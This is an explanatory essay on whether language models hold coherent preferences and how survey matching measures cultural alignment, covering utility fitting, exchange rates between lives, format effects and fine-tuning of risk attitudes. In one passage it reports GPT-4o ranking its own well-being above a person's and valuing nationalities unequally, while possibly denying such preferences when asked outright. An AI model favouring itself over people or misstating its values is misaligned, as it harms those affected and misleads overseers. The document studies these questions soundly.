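# Whether Language Models Have Humanlike Preferences, and Whether Matching Survey Answers Gives Them a Cultural Perspective

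## What is being compared: model preferences, human preferences and national surveys

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When asked how important religion is in life or whether abortion is ever justifiable, they usually answer. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving models the questionnaires that social scientists use on people. Some look for the country whose respondents answer most like the model. Others instruct the model to answer as a person from Egypt or Mexico and measure how closely its answers match those of people there. Researchers call this similarity *cultural alignment*. Developers use it to check their products for bias, and some social scientists hope that models can stand in for human respondents, who are slow and expensive to reach.

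Such a comparison mixes three separate questions. The first is whether the model has stable preferences at all, so that it gives the same answer when a question is reworded slightly. The second is whether its preferences cohere the way a person's do. The third is whether its answers agree with those of a particular population.

Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. A program that drew each answer at random from Egypt's survey results, in the proportions Egyptians gave, would match Egypt on every question over many runs. But it would sometimes answer that God is very important and sometimes that God is unimportant, and it would lose the links between answers, such as the tendency of devout respondents to reject abortion. A program that always preferred whichever option came first in the alphabet would make stable and consistent choices, but they would not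 resemble any person's.

### Preference, indifference and utility

Most tests of models' preferences borrow a minimal definition from economics. A customer in a café that sells tea, coffee and juice at the same price prefers tea to coffee if she would take the tea when offered both. She is *indifferent* between them if either would suit her equally well. Her preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of drinks, she either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if, whenever she likes tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as juice, she also likes tea at least as much as juice. A customer who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates transitivity, and she could pay a few pence for each swap and end up with the drink she started with.

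If her ranking is complete and transitive, we can assign each drink a number, its *utility*, so that drinks she prefers get higher numbers and drinks she is indifferent between get equal ones. Tea, coffee and juice could be 3, 2 and 1, or 30, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers become meaningful once she also chooses between gambles. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed coffee and a coin toss between tea and juice, then the utility of coffee is halfway between the utilities of tea and juice.

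Indifference is easy to confuse with having no ranking. A customer who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a free biscuit. Someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one of the salaries rises slightly, which means that her preferences are incomplete. A questionnaire with a single "no preference" box cannot distinguish the two cases, and a *forced choice*, which has no such box, records a preference in both.

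People break these rules too. They rate two things differently side by side than one at a time, and the design of the rating scale shifts their ratings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) modelled several of its tests on these known inconsistencies. Economic coherence is therefore a poor test of whether a model is humanlike. Models also break more basic rules. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing among investment portfolios responded to the economic content like textbook rational agents, but often gave identical portfolios different weights when the labels or positions changed. This violates reflexivity, the requirement that a thing be as good as itself. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models acting as judges made non-transitive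 choices, so the final ranking depended on which competitor was the baseline.

All survey comparisons concern *stated preferences*, the answers a model gives when asked what it prefers or values, regardless of what produces those answers. Revealed preferences are those shown by what it does. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, and had 20 models pick between tasks and then carry out the ones they picked. The distinction matters particularly for surveys because human answers to the World Values Survey correlate with behaviour outside the interview, but Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, caution against assuming the same of a model's answers.

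### How a model answers a questionnaire

A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could follow a prompt, the text a researcher or user supplies. If the prompt ends with a survey question and four numbered options, the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" form a distribution over the options. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, recorded these probabilities directly.

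Most studies let the model write out an answer instead, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly it picks. At temperature 1, each option comes up as often as its probability implies. At any other temperature T above 0, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the four options have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. At temperature 0.5, these become roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent. At temperature 0, the model picks the first option every time. Tao and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used temperature 0 for their main survey experiments because it makes results nearly repeatable. However, it also hides the difference between a model that leans slightly towards an answer and one that almost always gives it.

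Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by all sorts of writers. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, which changes the probabilities it gives to different answers. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare candidate replies and training makes the kind they favour more likely. Durmus and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF and on a list of written principles. They note that RLHF models tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than models that have only been pretrained. They were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have pushed GPT-3.5 towards more secular answers, but they say this is speculation, and OpenAI has published too little about its training for outsiders to check.

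Researchers often want to know a model's *default answers*, which here means the answers it gives when the prompt names no country, person or role. Such a prompt still has a language, a tone, an order of options and a required format. Tao and colleagues opened theirs with "You are an average human being" or a variant, such as "typical person" or "world citizen". These phrases name no country, but they ask the model to answer as a human. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did not tell the model to be human, but told it, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view", which presumes that it has one. When Durmus and colleagues let their model write freely about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgements. The researchers would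 not have seen that addition if they had allowed the model to answer only with a number.

Tone alone can change a model's answers considerably. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked their models the same ten questions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, always addressing the model as an unspecified human. Changing the tone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 units on the two-dimensional map of national values described below, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. To distinguish this effect from chance, they also repeated one fixed prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers used to start the random sampling.

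A *persona prompt* describes a person for the model to play. Wedgwood and colleagues used "Answer as if you are from" followed by the country. Khan and colleagues told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. With a *forecasting prompt*, researchers ask the model to predict someone's answer, as in "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" A model may respond differently to the two prompts even if it draws on the same facts about Egypt, so what a study measures depends partly on which prompt it uses.

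### The surveys

Most comparisons use human data from the World Values Survey, which has put many of the same questions to samples of adults across the world since the early 1980s. The European Values Study is a sister programme. Merging the two gives the Integrated Values Surveys, with 666,907 respondents between 1981 and 2022, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024). Both programmes have since started new rounds, the World Values Survey in January 2024 and the European Values Study in December 2025. Studies that use the merged file therefore compare new models with answers people gave in 2022 or earlier.

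Ten questions from these surveys place a country on the Inglehart–Welzel *cultural map*. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two short indices of political priorities and personal autonomy. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress well-being and individual autonomy. To draw the map, Tao and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the answers that preserve most of the differences between respondents. They then averaged respondents' scores within each country. The *cultural distance* between a model at (x, y) and a country at (a, b) is the straight-line distance between the two points, √((x − a)²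 + (y − b)²).

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) says that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions, which is a claim about how societies differ. Among individual respondents, Tao and colleagues found that the two components account for 39 per cent of the variation in the ten answers, so people can disagree about a great deal and still have the same position on the map. Some of the ten questions also fit a language model poorly. Wedgwood and colleagues left happiness and life satisfaction out of their own selection of 101 questions because such self-assessments do not apply to a model.

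The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede built a different framework from surveys of IBM employees around 1970 and later extended it to six dimensions: individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power), masculinity (a preference for achievement and material success), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. His Values Survey Module measures each with four questions, 24 in all. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page restricts it to comparing samples from two or more societies that are alike in everything but culture, and rules out its use on individuals or on a single group. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede described this as comparing "apples with apples". The restriction matters for anyone who gives the survey to a language model, because it is hard to say what a matched sample for a model would be.

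Hofstede's questionnaire performs badly even with people. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested three of its scales on 22,863 participants in 57 countries. If the four questions in a scale measure the same thing, countries that score high on one should score high on the others, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, should exceed about 0.70. They found values of 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. A model that fails to reproduce a country's Hofstede profile may therefore be failing to match something the questionnaire does not measure in people either.

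GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues assembled, trades a compact theory for breadth. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 of them from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. Many use agreement scales. One Pew question on whether men make better business executives offers four degrees of agreement and no middle. A World Values Survey question on whether employers should put natives before immigrants when jobs are scarce includes "neither agree nor disagree". To compare scales of different lengths, Khan and colleagues converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1:

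(rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

When answers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the midpoint of a five-point scale becomes 0.5. A four-point scale has only the values 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so a respondent with no leaning has to choose an answer that leans one way. Khan and colleagues found that removing the midpoint could produce a ranking of countries where there had been none.

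### What counts as a match

Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's respondents choose the first of four ordered options, 30 per cent the second, 20 per cent the third and 10 per cent the fourth. On the 0-to-1 scale their mean is 0.30 × 0.33 + 0.20 × 0.67 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.33. A model that always picks the second option has the same mean, so it matches the country perfectly on this measure, even though 70 per cent of respondents chose a different option.

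The normalised Wasserstein distance, which Wedgwood and colleagues use for ordered questions, reflects the difference. It measures what share of the answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Here 40 per cent must move one step up, 20 per cent one step down and 10 per cent two steps down. Each step is a third of the scale, so the distance is (0.40 + 0.20 + 2 × 0.10) / 3, or 0.27. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means that all the answers in one are at one end of the scale and all the answers in the other are at the opposite end.

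For options without an order, such as a list of national priorities, "how far" has no meaning. Wedgwood and colleagues then use total variation distance, the share of answers that must move at all, which is 0.70 in this example. Durmus and colleagues use one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance as their measure of similarity. This distance compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it too ignores the order of the options. The choice can reverse a verdict:

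| Model's answers | Gap in means | Wasserstein | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (base 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always option one | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Always option two | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half option one, half option three | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The Wasserstein distance places a model that always picks option two closer to the country's survey answers than one that always picks option one. The two measures that ignore the order of the options rank the two models the other way round.

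Setting the temperature to 0 makes this worse. A model whose probabilities were exactly 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent would match the country perfectly on this question, but at temperature 0 it would answer "option one" every time. That would put it in the top row, with a worse score than a model that reproduces only the average. No model that gives one fixed answer can get a distance below 0.27, because people in the country disagree. Wedgwood and colleagues collected 21,008 answers, which works out at one for each combination of question, country, model and prompt, so part of every distance they report comes from disagreement among the people surveyed.

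They deal with this partly by measuring change. Their *directional alignment* is the model's distance from the country before a prompt names it, minus the distance afterwards. If the model in the example moves from option one to option two, its answer shifts by a third of the scale, but its alignment improves by only 0.07, the largest gain any single answer could bring. A large change in the model's answers can therefore produce a small score. The cultural map has a different limitation. It keeps only two averages per country, so a model can match a country's point exactly while giving the same answers every time to questions that divide the country's citizens.

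## The view that models have coherent preferences of their own

One explanation for a model's answers to questions about values is that the model has values. On this view, training leaves it with a ranking of possible outcomes, and its answers to a questionnaire express that ranking. The ranking need not resemble any country's or person's, but it must exist before anyone asks about it and stay much the same when researchers measure it in different ways.

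Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Utility Engineering*. They argued that earlier studies treated a model's preferences as isolated answers, and they instead tested whether thousands of answers were consistent with one another. Their evidence comes from 23 models of early 2025, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

### From choices to utilities

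They started with 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Others are addressed to the model, such as "You receive a kayak." In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the reply. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, then swapped the two outcomes and asked ten more times. If a model picks the fall in poverty in 17 of 20 replies, its estimated probability of preferring that outcome is 0.85.

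Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers therefore started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a first ranking to the answers. They then asked about more pairs, focusing on outcomes that were close together in the ranking and had appeared in few questions so far.

To turn choices into utilities they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

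P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each. The square root is 1, and the formula predicts that the model will pick the first outcome 84 per cent of the time. If both variances rise to 2, the prediction drops to 69 per cent. The means supply the ranking, and the variances allow for wavering.

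A computer can fit utilities to any set of choices, even random ones, so a fit alone doesn't show that a model has coherent preferences. The test is whether utilities fitted to some pairs of options predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit. If the model made each choice independently, with no common ranking behind them, the predictions would be poor.

### The tests of coherence

The predictions were good, and they were better for larger and more able models. Mazeika and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also looked for cycles, which violate transitivity. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

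More capable models were also more decisive, and more often chose the same outcome when the order of the two options was swapped. The researchers treat this as a sign that the models' preferences become more complete, but it is a loose sign, because a model with complete preferences can still be indifferent between many outcomes.

Low rates of cycling do not guarantee a single ranking, either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that no single ranking with identically distributed noise could explain the choices of any language model it tested. The Thurstonian model here is more flexible, though, because it gives each outcome its own variance.

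In other experiments, the models compared gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models followed this rule more closely, both when the prompt stated the probabilities and when it didn't. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should be a weighted average over the candidates who might win.

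Another experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with a given probability. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations reflected the endings they were likely to bring. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

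The researchers also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal activity. The probes estimated an outcome's utility from the model's activity as it processed a description of that outcome alone, without a second option. In larger models, these estimates predicted the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a ranking appears only when a model has two options to compare, but it does not establish that the model uses the information when it chooses.

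To test this, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but they only had to name a painting, not act on the choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) set a harder test by checking whether models produce better work when the prompt offers them an outcome they rank highly. It found no such effect across 8,400 blind comparisons of quality, even though the high and low outcomes differed by an average of 2.18 units of fitted utility. If a person worked no harder for a prize she claimed to want, we would doubt her claim, but a model may rank outcomes without having anything like motivation.

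GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later are humanlike in a way that the other results are not. When offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, steeply over the first months and more gently afterwards, as people tend to do. Economists usually consider this inconsistent, because someone who discounts this way may plan to wait for the larger sum and then change her mind as the smaller one gets closer.

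Much of this coherence could instead come from what models have learned about human preferences. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can learn that people would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid strike. If it answered every question from that knowledge, its choices would be transitive and would predict one another, and larger models, which learn more, would do better on every test. The models' utilities also grew more alike as their ability increased, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest is due to overlapping training data. They reply that utilities have far more structure than an ordinary bias and can guide action. But the coherence tests alone cannot distinguish a model that prefers an outcome from one that has learned that people prefer it.

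### Exchange rates between lives

The result that drew most attention concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of people from different countries, and estimated a utility for each number N and country X. They then fitted a logarithmic curve for each country:

U(N people from X) = a·ln(N) + b

Both a and b vary by country. The value b is the utility of saving one person, because ln(1) = 0, and a shows how quickly utility grows with the number saved. To find how many American lives GPT-4o treats as equal to one Japanese life, we set the two utilities equal and solve for N:

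N = exp( (b for Japan − b for the US) / a for the US )

The researchers combined comparisons in both directions and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. It traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny any such preference when asked outright, which the researchers take as a reason to infer values from many choices instead.

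In this formula, the exchange rate depends on a as well as on the gap in utility between nationalities. Suppose that saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.46 higher than saving one American. If a is 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 to one. If a is 0.2, so that utility hardly rises with the number saved, the same gap gives a rate of ten to one. A large ratio can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a mild one in a model that barely prefers saving ten people to saving one.

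The researchers checked whether the utilities depended on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long records of software work. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a correlation mostly reflects whether two sets of utilities put outcomes in a similar order with similar spacing, and it can stay high even when the exchange rate between two neighbouring outcomes changes considerably.

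### Reading utilities from a model's scores

Mazeika and colleagues inferred utilities from choices, as an economist does with people. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster show that in some models they can be read directly. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* formula turns these scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, then

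P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Now imagine a chooser who assigns each token the utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

and picks the token with the highest total. The term εᵢ is random noise, drawn separately for each token from a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. Buchanan and Foster prove that this chooser behaves exactly as the softmax formula prescribes.

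The proof is short. Hold the noise on token i fixed at ε. A rival token j then falls below i with probability exp(−exp(−(ε + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ))). Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals gives the chance that i beats every one of them, and averaging over the possible values of ε gives

P(i) = 1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

which is the softmax formula with top and bottom divided by exp(uᵢ/τ). This is the random-utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden applied to human choices in the 1970s. With people, researchers have to estimate u from behaviour. With an open-weight model, one whose internal values anyone can download, they can record it.

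The equivalence is a mathematical fact about softmax, so it would hold even for a model that gave a high score to the letter A whatever A stood for. The scores count as preferences only if they stay with the same options from one question to the next. Buchanan and Foster checked this in June 2026 by giving twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, with each portfolio described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven of the twelve were open-weight, and the group included Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and the older GPT-4o.

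They ran six tests, each based on an axiom of choice theory and scored from 0 to 1:

| Test | What a model must do to pass | Scores across the twelve models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 in every model |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 in every model |
| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
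| Completeness | Put its probability on the letters offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios unchanged when an inferior third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Reflexivity | Give the same portfolio equal probability under both letters | 0.000 to 0.836 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity score in the paper's results table, but the text gives the minimum as 0.957, which is the lowest score among the other eleven models.

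Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. GPT-4o scored 0.009, meaning it gave one of two identical portfolios more than 99 per cent of the probability. A chooser that has to pick one loses nothing either way, but if it is indifferent, it should pick each equally often.

The failures of independence have more serious consequences. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a third, worse than both, was added. The addition usually didn't change which of the two the model preferred, but it did change how strongly the model preferred it.

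Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of position before scoring most of the tests, so the high scores describe preferences after that correction. In the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14 per cent of choices that involved a trade-off between risk and return, and 42 per cent of those in which the two portfolios had nearly equal utility. We would expect this pattern if a stable preference competed with a weaker pull towards one position. The pattern also means that position matters most on the questions where a preference would be most informative, because no answer is plainly right.

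### A default attitude to risk

Passing the first three tests takes little more than knowing that high returns are good and risk is bad. How much return a model will give up for safety is a matter of taste, and here the models differed. Buchanan and Foster described this taste with a single number, β, in the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model avoids risk. It was positive in all twelve models, and ranged from about 0.003 in Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 in Ministral 3 (8B).

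When β is 0.0066, a safe portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 has the same value as a risky one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. According to the fitted formula, Qwen should choose the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one. Nobody had told either model how cautious to be, so this counts as a default preference if that means a preference a model has when its instructions don't specify one.

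The strength of the models' risk aversion varied with how the researchers ran the test. When they presented the options in a compact table, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and that of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.009 to 0.0002. When they let four of the models reason before answering, β fell in two and rose in two. No model became risk-seeking in any of these variations.

Buchanan and Foster also showed that they could set a model's attitude to risk. They picked a target β and, for each pair of portfolios, calculated the odds that an investor with that β would give. They then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) further, or *fine-tuned* it, until its scores produced those odds. On pairs not used in training, a target of 0.0001 yielded an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 yielded 0.00456. Both fine-tuned models scored above 0.98 on reflexivity, up from 0.836, because the training also penalised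 any preference for a position. An earlier version trained without those penalties also reached the low target but scored only 0.606 on reflexivity.

Mazeika and colleagues had done something similar with a broader set of preferences. They had a larger model play a panel of American citizens and vote on pairs of outcomes, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to reproduce the votes. Llama's agreement with the panel's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

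These experiments partly support this view. A preference can be stored in the model itself and shape its answers to new questions without a reminder in the prompt. But it is the model's "own" only in that sense, because a few hours of training can replace it with another preference that passes the same tests.

### The "no preference" option

Khan and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the exchange rates. They suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because the question gave it no way to decline. They took 11 countries from the original experiment and asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving lives in one country and in another. They tested all 55 pairs three times in each direction, at the original temperature of 1. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison, so every country averaged exactly 0.50. On a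 four-point scale without a middle, the averages differed, which produced a ranking of countries.

Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the question format, and that it is a mistake to call them deeply ingrained biases. GPT-4o treated the countries equally every time it was given a way to do so. This certainly rules out the simplest reading of the exchange rates, that GPT-4o favours some nationalities and will act on that preference whenever it can.

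GPT-4o may still have a ranking, because the two experiments measured different things, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They averaged ratings, whereas the original study derived exchange rates from curves fitted over different numbers of lives. An average of 0.50 means that GPT-4o expresses no preference between equal numbers of Americans and Japanese, but it does not show how the model would choose between five Americans and one Japanese person.

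This matters because unequal numbers, unlike equal ones, could show whether "no preference" means indifference, as the free biscuit did for tea and coffee. If GPT-4o is indifferent between one American and one Japanese life, it should choose five Americans over one Japanese person, even with the neutral option available. If it still answers "no preference", it is refusing to compare lives or cannot rank them. If it picks the one Japanese person, the exchange rates describe a real preference.

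The neutral reply may also be a product of training. An assistant that had learned from human feedback to treat nationalities equally would choose "No preference" whenever a question compared nationalities directly, whatever its other choices implied. People also sometimes deny a prejudice in an interview but show it in whom they hire. Neither experiment settles how to interpret the difference between the neutral replies and the forced choices. A defender of the exchange rates can say that the five-point scale measures what GPT-4o has learned to say about equality, while the forced choice measures its underlying preferences. A critic can answer that the learned commitment to equality is as much a part of the model as the lean that appears when it can't give a neutral answer, and is a better guide to what the model will do.

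Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method already allows for indifference. When a model has no preference but must choose, it often gives the same letter whichever option is listed first, and averaging over the two orders turns this into an even split. For example, GPT-4o always chose a car over $1,000 and always chose $10,000 over the car. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Treating such answers as indifference also improved the fit of the utilities across many models.

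The example shows that a model can prefer a letter at one sum and still choose sensibly at higher and lower sums. But the sums are far apart. A model that is indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $6,000, its preferences would be incomplete, like those of the person torn between two careers, and assigning each outcome a single utility would overstate their precision.

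Models differ in how often they still state a preference when they can give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply that they preferred both equally or that it depends. Between 48.2 and 100 per cent of replies were neutral, depending on the model.

The researchers ranked the values using only the remaining replies and compared the result with a second ranking, based on forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when both sets of choices were forced. Excluding the comparisons on which a model stays neutral can therefore leave preferences that carry over to other questions. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero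 or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained to support a ranking.

### Rewording the question

A separate objection is that the models may have understood the question differently than intended. The original prompt describes two outcomes as observations about the world, so a model might take it to ask which piece of news would be more welcome, rather than which group it would save at the expense of the other. News that someone has recovered from an illness also implies that the person was ill, which may be more surprising in some countries than in others.

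One critic reran the published code with reworded options. The original wording set "600 Christians are saved" against "500 Muslims are saved", while the new wording stated in each option who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o traded 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life in the critic's run of the original wording, but only 1.7 with the new wording. The exchange rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. GPT-4o still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese ones and Japanese lives above American ones, but most of the difference between them disappeared.

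The original study's first author replied that the prompt was meant to be about the state of the world that each piece of news implies. He argued that spelling out the deaths describes a different state, so the utilities need not be identical. He agreed that the models do not contain a single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He thinks answers given with and without reasoning can both reflect utilities, just as a person's first reaction and considered judgement can both reflect her own views.

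That is a reasonable defence of the claim that models have preferences, but it makes the exchange rates much less alarming. If a sentence about who dies, or a few lines of reasoning, removes most of a sixfold difference, then the difference is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real emergency, where the prompt would contain far more detail than either version of the question.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found the same division between order and magnitude on a larger scale. They fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and placed the choices within different writing tasks, such as a news article or a school essay. The broad order of outcome categories stayed the same across tasks, but rankings within a category varied substantially, and exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

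Exchange rates are fragile because each is an exponential of a difference in utility, so a shift too small to reorder the outcomes can still change the rate substantially. With a slope of 0.2, a change of 0.18 in the utility gap between two countries changes the rate by a factor of about 2.5. The evidence for coherent preferences is therefore strongest for coarse rankings, such as a preference for less poverty or less financial risk, and weakest for claims about how many lives of one kind a model would give up for another.

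## The view that the way of asking produces the preferences

If one sentence about who dies can remove most of a sixfold difference, the original question may have created the preference rather than distorted an existing one. On this view, a model that calls religion "rather important" has no settled position on religion. The question, the options and the required format make one reply the most probable, and a different format would have favoured a different reply. Khan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, and their experiment with a "no preference" option is one application of it.

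The view does not settle whether a model has any leanings apart from the effects of format. It might have none, or it might have leanings too weak to withstand those effects, so that no single questionnaire reveals them. In both cases its answers should change when the options are reordered, and a small calculation shows why we cannot use that change to distinguish them.

Suppose a question has two options, and their content gives "important" a score 0.5 higher than "not important". Suppose also that whichever option comes first gets an extra 0.8. With "important" first, the gap is 1.3, and the softmax formula gives it a probability of 79 per cent. With "important" second, the gap is −0.3 and the probability is 43 per cent. At temperature 0, the model would always answer "important" in the first order and "not important" in the second. It still has a leaning towards "important", which averaging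 the two probabilities nearly recovers, giving 61 per cent where content alone would give 62. If the leaning were 2 instead of 0.5, reversing the options would not change the answer at temperature 0. A changed answer therefore means that the format had a stronger effect than the leaning, which may still exist. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment is consistent with this, since position mostly decided the close choices.

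*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 43 models and measured separately how an option's position and its letter affected their answers. Both had an effect on most questions, and the smaller models were particularly biased towards the letter A. When the options were in random order, the models spread their answers almost evenly over them. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular political quiz, and found that most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of its options. Models gave different answers when they were not forced to choose, and different answers again when the questions were open-ended. Their answers also depended on how the researchers forced a choice and how they phrased the request.

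### Reversing a list of options

Khan and colleagues asked whether such changes are large compared with the differences between countries. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. From GlobalOpinionQA they took 180 rating-scale questions that had answers from all 15 countries in their sample, and this experiment used only those with four options. They numbered the options from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important" in one version of a question and reversed the order in another. They also compared prompts that asked for the option's number with prompts that asked for its exact text.

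The study compared these shifts with the spread between countries, a standard deviation of 0.114 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both changes moved the answers of all five models, often shifting a model's average over all the questions by more than 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so an average moves by 0.114 if about a third of the answers shift one step in the same direction. Reversing the options could therefore move a model further than a typical country lies from the international average.

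The average can also hide instability. A model might answer "1" to half the questions and "4" to the other half, whatever the options meant. Reversing the order of the options would then move every answer from one extreme to the other, but the average would stay at 0.5. Khan and colleagues therefore also report the shifts in individual answers.

Reversing the list also changed the number attached to each option, so the test can't separate a habit of choosing certain positions from a habit of choosing certain numbers. The models also ran at temperature 0, where a slight change in probability can move an answer by a whole step, as in the calculation above. The shifts therefore show how unreliable a single answer is, but they may exaggerate how much the underlying probabilities changed.

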